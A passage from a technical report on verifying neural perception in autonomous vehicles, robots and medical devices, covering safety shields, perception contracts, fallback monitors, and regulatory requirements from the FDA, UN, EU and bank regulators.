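The interval shield reduced failures on both tasks where it could run, though on Obstacle it did so largely by stopping the vehicle. On TaxiNet the advantage is less certain than the table suggests, because each row shows the best of nine settings, which favours lucky results. In a separate experiment that varied the interval width, the lowest failure rates were 27% with intervals and 29.5% with single values. At those settings, the single-value shield finished 70% of runs safely and the interval shield 53.5%. All of these failure rates are too high for use at an airport. A shield can block a dangerous turn, but it can't determine the aircraft's position from an image that doesn't show it clearly.

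The interval calculations were impractical for CartPole and Refuel. Even on TaxiNet, each decision took about 83 milliseconds, compared with less than a hundredth of a millisecond for the single-value shield. A faster version, which tracks a sample of 500 possible beliefs, ran on all four tasks but has no guarantee, because the sample may miss the most dangerous belief. It got stuck in every Refuel run. A much cruder shield that used only the latest observation finished 97% of Refuel runs and failed in the other 3%.

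Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one, using the simulated robot's images instead of the real taxiway data:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Intervals | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single values | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The best choice depends on how much harm stopping does. If a stationary aircraft only delays traffic, the cautious conformal shield has the advantage of the fewest accidents, but it is hardly worth installing when it finishes only one run in 50. Its main disadvantage is that it discards probabilities. The set can include both a state with a 40% chance of being the true one and a state with a 1% chance, and either can rule out an action. The shield also doesn't use earlier images. The comparison did not test what happens when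 a new controller makes the calibration data unrepresentative.

### Checking an old model in a new place

A company that moves a verified system to another airport or city needs to know whether the old error rates still apply. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate the probability that they do. The researchers first use data from the original environment to build a model with intervals for the error rates, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of success consistent with those intervals. They then use data from the new environment to estimate, for each state, the probability that the new environment's true error rates lie inside the old intervals.

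The conclusion is a nested statement, such as "with 70% confidence, the system has at least a 58% chance of success". A regulator can learn more from this than from a pass or fail, because it separates doubt about the system's performance from doubt about whether the model fits the new place.

The width of the intervals has opposite effects on the two numbers. Suppose engineers find three errors in 100 dangerous cases at the new site, which is close to the old rate of 3.2%. If they had no earlier opinion about the new rate, the probability that it lies between 2.8% and 3.7% is only about 20%, because 100 cases are too few to locate it that precisely. The probability that it lies between 0.4% and 12% is more than 99%. Wide intervals therefore pass the check easily, but the model checker then has to allow for error rates as high as 12%, so it can prove much less about safety.

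Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. In four tests in the original environment, the vehicle always succeeded, and the calculated confidence in the model was between 65% and 78%. In ten tests with a large error added to the estimated position of the target, success fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence fell to zero, so the method separated the two groups perfectly. But the researchers left out smaller errors because they were not certain whether the old model still applied. An operator would most need help in those cases, since a failure rate of about half or more would be obvious without a statistical test.

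The overall confidence is also the median across all states, so the error rates could be wrong in almost half of them without lowering it much. A vehicle might spend most of its time in those states. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some states had too little data for a reliable figure, but a proof about the whole system needs the intervals to hold wherever the vehicle goes.

The result can depend heavily on how finely engineers divide the space into states. For the same simulated vehicle, the proven probability of success rose from 3.6% with squares one unit wide to 99.98% with squares half a unit wide. With larger squares, the model checker includes combinations of position and movement that cannot occur, so a low proven figure may mean only that the model is too coarse. Smaller squares give a more precise answer but require more data and computing time.

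### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start from the controller and calculate how large an error it can tolerate. Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop and brakes when the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead falls to 40 metres. The car will stop in time if the network never overestimates the distance by more than 15 metres, a limit that is a simple perception contract. This calculation ignores the short delay between images.

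Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. For each true state *x*, a contract lists a set of permitted outputs, *M*(*x*). It must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every environment covered by the contract, the network's actual output for state *x* is in *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** whichever output in *M*(*x*) the controller receives, its action keeps the system within a chosen set of safe states.

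Engineers can prove correctness mathematically, because it concerns only the controller and the machine's movement. They usually have to check conformance by testing, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Researchers have used contracts to analyse lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. Watson and colleagues point out that a contract, unlike a calculation with error rates, gives no probability of an accident if the network breaks it. A network that exceeds the limit once in a million images fails the contract just as one that exceeds it daily does.

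A contract is hard to enforce at run time because the true state is unknown. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse it, training a second network to estimate the set of states that could have produced the first network's output. They then give the controller the output that would match the most dangerous of those states. If the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead is 30 metres, but in fog the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 36 metres, the controller acts as if it were 22.

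They tested this on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control in various kinds of weather. In 45 scenarios the uncorrected car broke a safety requirement, and the correction prevented this in 33 (73%). The car took only 2.8% longer on average to complete the corrected scenarios, so it was not just driving very slowly. The other 12 failed at least partly because the estimated set did not always contain the true state. The second network can also be wrong, and if both networks are confidently wrong, the controller gets no warning. The 73% covers only scenarios in which the original system failed, so it does not show whether the correction ever causes new accidents. For example, if it makes a car brake hard for a distant vehicle, the driver behind may not stop in time.

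Geng and colleagues treat each complete recorded run as one data point when they calculate their error limits, so the limits allow for errors that are correlated over time. Because the runs use the controller being verified, the method avoids the change of policy that undermines conformal shields, but engineers need new recordings if they change the controller.

Their main improvement is to allow different error limits in different places. For a simulated car climbing a hill with blurred images, setting separate limits for seven regions reduced the total size of the calculated range of positions by 21% compared with the best limits that varied only over time. For a small racing car, where most of the error occurred near a corner, they could prove that the car stayed 21 centimetres from the walls, up only slightly from 20. That proof covered five seconds of driving and took more than 200 hours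 of computing.

### Assumptions that researchers leave out

Each of these guarantees depends on assumptions that engineers must identify if they want to use it. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time protection of software-directed machines. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, about four assumptions and three guarantees per paper.

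Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often applied only if the system started in certain states. The most common assumptions concerned the mathematical model. The papers often described assumptions about sensors and perception too vaguely, and they rarely stated assumptions about neural networks. This gap is serious because perception is usually the part engineers understand least. An assumption that sensor error is bounded is of little use to an engineer without the size of the bound, the conditions in which it holds and a way to test it.

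Li and colleagues distinguish a guarantee about a model from a guarantee about a real machine. The first carries over to the second only if its assumptions hold. For example, a proof may assume that data in use come from the same distribution as the data used to build the model. If that is false, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer applies to the machine. They recommend that researchers describe and test the limits of sensing and perception, and clearly state their assumptions about the network and the starting conditions a guarantee needs.

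The survey does not measure how often researchers make each assumption across the field, because Li and colleagues chose papers with clear guarantees and left out some that resembled others in the collection. Deciding what counts as an unstated assumption also takes judgement, but Li and colleagues have published their database, so other researchers can check those decisions.

### Driving networks without labels

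All the methods above need a separate estimate of the world, such as a label or a distance, but an end-to-end driving network does not. It maps camera images, and often other sensor data, directly to a steering angle or a path for the car to follow.

In an influential early example, Bojarski and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia (2016, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*) trained a network to copy human steering from front-camera images. They added images from left and right cameras, paired with corrected steering angles, to teach the network to return to the centre after drifting. They reported that the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical local drive, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. They counted each human intervention as six seconds, so 98% means one intervention every five minutes. Newer networks are far more capable, and Tesla moved its driver-assistance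 software to an end-to-end design in 2024.

There is a good case for this approach, because a fixed list of labels discards information. The label "pedestrian" does not show whether the person is looking at a phone or has just made eye contact with the driver, but an end-to-end network can use such details without anyone having to define them. Developers can also train the whole system to drive well, instead of training one part to label accurately and hoping that better labels produce better driving. Misclassifying a parked van as a lorry counts as an error in a confusion matrix but may not change the right path. A network without labels also avoids a fault seen in the Tempe crash, where the software discarded an object's history when its label changed.

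The disadvantage is that engineers have much less to verify. Without labels there is no confusion matrix, so they cannot use DeepDECS or an interval shield, or calculate how large a perception error the controller would tolerate. They may also be unable to tell whether a mistake came from perception or from the choice of action. They can still test the car as a whole, but showing that deaths are rare would then require driving the enormous distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

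Some end-to-end systems also output the objects they detect and the movements they predict. This helps engineers investigate mistakes and gives a monitor something to check. But the network's path may not depend on those outputs as a person would expect. A box drawn correctly around a pedestrian does not prove that the network took the pedestrian into account when it chose the path.

A more promising compromise is to let the network drive and add a conventional fallback. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this kind of design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, more reliable one takes over before the machine reaches a state from which it cannot recover. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a similar arrangement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with an end-to-end network as the main driving system and a conventional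 safety system running in parallel.

The calculation behind a simple fallback is easy to verify. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and braking at a rate *a*, needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this is about 37 metres. A monitor can reject any path that would leave less than this distance, plus a margin, to a stationary obstacle. It doesn't need to know how the network chose the path or whether the obstacle is a person or a pole.

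The monitor still has to detect that something solid is in the way, but this is easier than identifying which of 200 kinds of object it is, and radar or laser sensors can help. Engineers can measure how often the monitor misses an obstacle or reacts when nothing is there, and use those rates in the methods described above. They also need to count how often the network and the monitor fail together, since glare or heavy rain may affect both.

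A fallback also protects only against the dangers its designers included. A rule about stopping distances would not keep a car from passing a school bus or entering a closed lane, and braking is the wrong response if a lorry is close behind. But with a fallback, engineers can prove a few properties of an end-to-end car from stated assumptions about the sensors and brakes, even if nobody can verify the network that does most of the driving.

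## What regulators and safety standards ask developers to show

The regulations and standards described here mostly require test results, a plan for dealing with faults and, increasingly, an assurance case. None requires a mathematical proof that a system is safe. The sectors differ most in whether anyone outside the company checks the developer's evidence before the system goes into use.

### The FDA's special controls

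The FDA authorised the Aletta blood-draw robot through its De Novo route for new types of low- to moderate-risk devices. It also set special controls that every device of that type must meet. According to MedTech Dive, other companies that meet these controls can bring similar robots to the American market through the 510(k) route.

In its announcement, the FDA gives only the subjects of these controls, which include labelling, performance testing and clinical testing. The controls it set in 2018 for eye-screening software such as IDx-DR show how specific they can be. Among other things, the maker of such software must:

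- describe the algorithm fully and specify the minimum quality of camera;
- measure sensitivity, specificity and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, with confidence intervals, in the expected conditions of use;
- justify any assumption that several images of one patient are independent;
- measure how much the results vary between users and between cameras;
- train operators and test whether the training works;
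- set out how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The independence requirement matters because diabetic eye disease usually affects both eyes, so 1,000 photographs of 500 people count as fewer than 1,000 separate cases. The controls set no minimum sensitivity, but the IDx-DR trial had its own preset targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The system met the sensitivity target only narrowly, with 87%.

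A blood-draw robot needs broader tests than eye-screening software. The FDA's definition of such robots covers finding the vessel, aiming the needle and inserting it, and a draw can fail at any of these steps.

### Changing a model after authorisation

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has allowed an exception for changes the FDA has approved in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the intended changes and assess their benefits and risks. It should also explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version.

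Suppose a company wants hospitals to adjust the threshold of its chest X-ray classifier, since a threshold set elsewhere can miss almost every case of a disease. Its plan could require each hospital to test the new threshold on at least 200 local images that show the disease and use it only if sensitivity reaches 90%. The company could repeat the process at other hospitals without a new submission for each one. It could not use the plan to add a disease the FDA had never reviewed.

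The FDA would still have to judge whether the test was strict enough. If the classifier found exactly 180 of the 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 85% to 93%. A plan covers only changes that the company makes. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the error rate may change even though the software has not.

### Safety cases for road vehicles

In the US, car makers certify their own vehicles, while in the EU a public authority must approve each type before sale. In both places, developers of automated vehicles increasingly rely on assurance cases, which the industry calls safety cases.

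UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case that addresses each relevant item in its long lists of hazards and common mistakes. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a driving test. It also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check whether the safety case still holds once the vehicles are in use. For example, if a safety case assumes that cars almost never enter closed lanes, the company should revise it after several such incidents in one day. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

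ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. A network that misses a pedestrian often has not malfunctioned, so ISO 21448 is usually more relevant to classifier errors. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on setting safety requirements for AI, checking data, testing, monitoring and writing the assurance argument. It leaves developers to work out acceptable error rates for their own systems.

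In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum approved two texts because countries have different legal systems. The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the Global Technical Regulation can also serve countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

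Neither the UN Regulation nor the Global Technical Regulation was directly binding on manufacturers in December 2026. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object to the UN Regulation, which will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. The Global Technical Regulation applies only where a country puts it into national law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

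Under that draft, a manufacturer needs a safety management system with regular audits, evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, a safety case, and a process for reporting incidents after launch. Some requirements are absolute, such as the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley found no numerical performance limits. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group similarly said that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. Authorities could therefore disagree about how much evidence is enough. A guidance document meant to prevent this was still a draft going into a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

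A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, available in the EUR-Lex legal database, requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. A note gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that limit is one death per 250 million miles, well under half the American rate for human drivers.

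By the 3/*p* rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to demonstrate a rate of at most one death per 10 million hours. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would take more than three years to accumulate those hours, so the safety case submitted for approval has to rely mostly on other evidence.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds more concrete rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing the tests. The regulation also lifts a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type with this function.

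But the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in many of these tests, meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If it specified a standing child, the tests would reveal little about how the system handles a child crouching to pick up a toy. The authority can ask for additional scenarios, but its staff may not think of this one.

### Machine learning in aircraft

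The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works in a team with a person, and Level 3 decides and acts largely by itself. In 2024, EASA published detailed guidance for the first two levels, and in November 2025 it proposed turning this approach into formal specifications. The proposal also covers only Levels 1 and 2, so a perception system that steered an aircraft without a pilot's supervision could not be approved under it.

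EASA's central idea is what it calls learning assurance, under which developers would justify the steps that produced a neural network's weights. In conventional aviation software, every piece of code must be traceable to a requirement, but nobody can trace an individual weight that way. Developers must therefore define the operating conditions, show that the data cover them, record how they trained the network, and test it on separate data. They then have to check that the network still behaves the same way on the aircraft's own computer. For a system like TaxiNet, a data set without enough dark images would fail the data coverage step, before anyone calculated an average error rate.

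### Model-risk rules for banks

American banks follow the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued it in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers fraud classifiers and credit models, but not generative AI or AI agents. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, such as a cap on order size, because they don't count as models.

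The guidance divides validation into three parts. Reviewers examine whether the model's design suits its purpose, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor whether it keeps working as customers and markets change. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank that urgently needs a model sooner should consider safeguards such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

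A bank's model reviewers should provide "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. They may be the bank's own employees. When a bank buys a model, someone still has to validate it, even if the supplier keeps the code and training data secret.

Comparing a fraud model's outputs with outcomes is difficult because the bank can't observe whether a blocked payment was really fraudulent. The guidance leaves the method to the bank, which could let through a random sample of the payments its model would block, as Stripe does, or check only the payments it accepted.

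The Federal Reserve and the other regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. One of these regulators is the OCC, whose bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, which the guidance does not cover.

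In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover model identification and risk ranking, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk when a model performs badly. Each bank must make a senior manager responsible and assess itself against the principles. Like the American guidance, the statement does not require an outside reviewer or a maximum error rate. Neither document covers a hedge fund that trades on a classifier's forecasts unless the fund belongs to a bank.

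### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes its main requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. For many of these systems, the requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products.

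The Act treats this reference's main examples as follows:

| System | Treatment under the Act | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Fraud detection | Excluded from the credit-scoring category | – |
| Share trading | Not on the high-risk list | – |
| Medical AI that needs outside certification | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in cars and aircraft | High-risk, but regulated through vehicle and aviation law | No direct date |

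Eye-screening software belongs in the fourth row. The Aletta very probably does too, if its vein-finding software counts as AI, because an error in that software can injure a patient.

Once the requirements apply, providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and declare how accurate their systems are. They must design systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. If a system continues to learn in use, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs, as with the bank whose forecasts caused defaults. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Providers of credit-scoring software can assess their own compliance, but an outside body must check medical AI in this category.

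### An assurance argument for the goods-carrying robot

Several of these rules call for an assurance argument but do not show how to write one for a neural network. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) shows how. Calinescu helped develop this method, which the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and a section of the argument. They usually draw the argument as a tree, with broad claims supported by narrower ones.

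Suppose the DeepDECS robot uses the controller that needs a verified "clear" label before the robot moves near another one, and its owner will accept a collision risk of at most 1.5% for each stretch between waypoints. This limit is the system-level requirement, which is where AMLAS starts.

The engineers first have to turn this into a requirement for the classifier. In the simplified model used earlier, the risk stays below 1.5% if the classifier gives a verified "clear" label in no more than 4% of dangerous encounters. That becomes the claim to support:

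*When the robot is on a collision course, the probability of a verified "clear" label is at most 4%.*

The main evidence is the measured rate of 3.2%, with an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3.7%. AMLAS also requires evidence that the test was fair. The people who trained the network must not have seen the test cases, and the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For deployment, the engineers must show that the confidence check runs in time on the robot's computer and that the robot waits if the network produces no output.

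A reviewer should check most carefully whether the test cases resemble the dangerous encounters in the warehouse. Suppose the network makes this error in 2% of cases when the other robot approaches from the front and 14% when it approaches from the side. If a tenth of the test cases were side approaches, the average error rate would be 3.2%, which matches the measured rate. If half of the dangerous encounters in the warehouse are side approaches, the error rate in use will be 8% and the collision risk about 2.8%, almost twice the limit.

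More test cases with the same mix would not reveal the problem, so the reviewer should ask for error rates by direction and a record of the directions robots approach from in the warehouse. The record has to come from journeys with the new controller, because a robot that waits more often may also meet more traffic from the side. If the engineers only have data from simulated journeys, they could limit the robot to a quiet area until they have collected data from real ones.

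### What a proof contributes

In the robot's assurance case, formal verification can provide strong evidence for the step from the 4% error rate to the 1.5% collision risk, because that step is a calculation about a model. It cannot support the 4% itself, which depends on the conditions the robot encounters, so the case needs separate evidence about data and operating conditions.

Existing safety standards give proofs a limited role. ISO 26262 recommends but does not require formal verification for car software at its two highest risk levels. In aviation, the DO-333 supplement lets developers of conventional software replace some tests with proofs, but they must still run tests on the real hardware. EASA has studied formal methods as one way to show that a neural network's output is stable. The FDA requires "software verification", meaning a check that software meets its specification, which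 developers can do by testing. The bank guidance does not mention mathematical proof of a model's behaviour.

Researchers in formal verification also combine it with other evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), a report from a specialist workshop, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. One of its case studies is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable. The vehicle's developers verified networks that label sonar data, as well as parts of the full control loop, and used the results alongside simulations and a structured assurance argument.

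A robotic arm for catching space debris is another case that shows why a proof needs support from physical tests. The engineers wrote 20 requirements and checked the system with mathematical verification and run-time monitors. When they tested the physical hardware, they found gaps in some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

### Flexible evidence or fixed numbers

Regulators have good reasons to avoid a single numerical test. Systems differ too much for one measure to suit all of them. A limit on misread road signs, for instance, would be of little use for a car that takes speed limits from a map. Developers may also tune a network to a fixed test, as researchers probably did with the Finnish share data. And a test can measure the wrong thing, as the EU's distance-based test for speed assistance does.

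Flexibility also has practical advantages for international rules. Sidley points out that the Global Technical Regulation has to work both in countries that approve vehicles before sale and in those that don't, and that each country may set stricter rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working group that China's regulation builds on the draft with more detailed provisions.

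The main argument for fixed requirements concerns who decides what is safe enough. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a draft of the EU's rules for automated vehicles because the draft let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own products. Two companies could then expose pedestrians on the same street to different levels of risk without consulting them or their government.

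NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requests comments on a draft that compares an automated system with a "competent and careful human driver". In its response, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, considers this a reasonable starting point but argues that manufacturers and regulators need objective criteria to apply it. It also warns that without independent review, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its cars are ready. This is a serious risk in the United States, where car makers certify their own vehicles. Cruise's incomplete crash reports show that a company may leave out the most damaging facts.

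An authority can reconcile these positions by setting the acceptable risk for the whole system and letting the developer choose the sensors, network and controller, and the evidence that they meet the limit. This avoids writing a required classifier accuracy into law, when the accuracy needed depends on what the controller does with each label. It also stops the developer from deciding how much danger other people must accept.

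Numerical limits work best for events common enough to count, such as injury crashes rather than deaths. Regulators would need to know how far the cars had driven to check these limits, so Consumer Reports wants companies to include mileage in the reports they must file.
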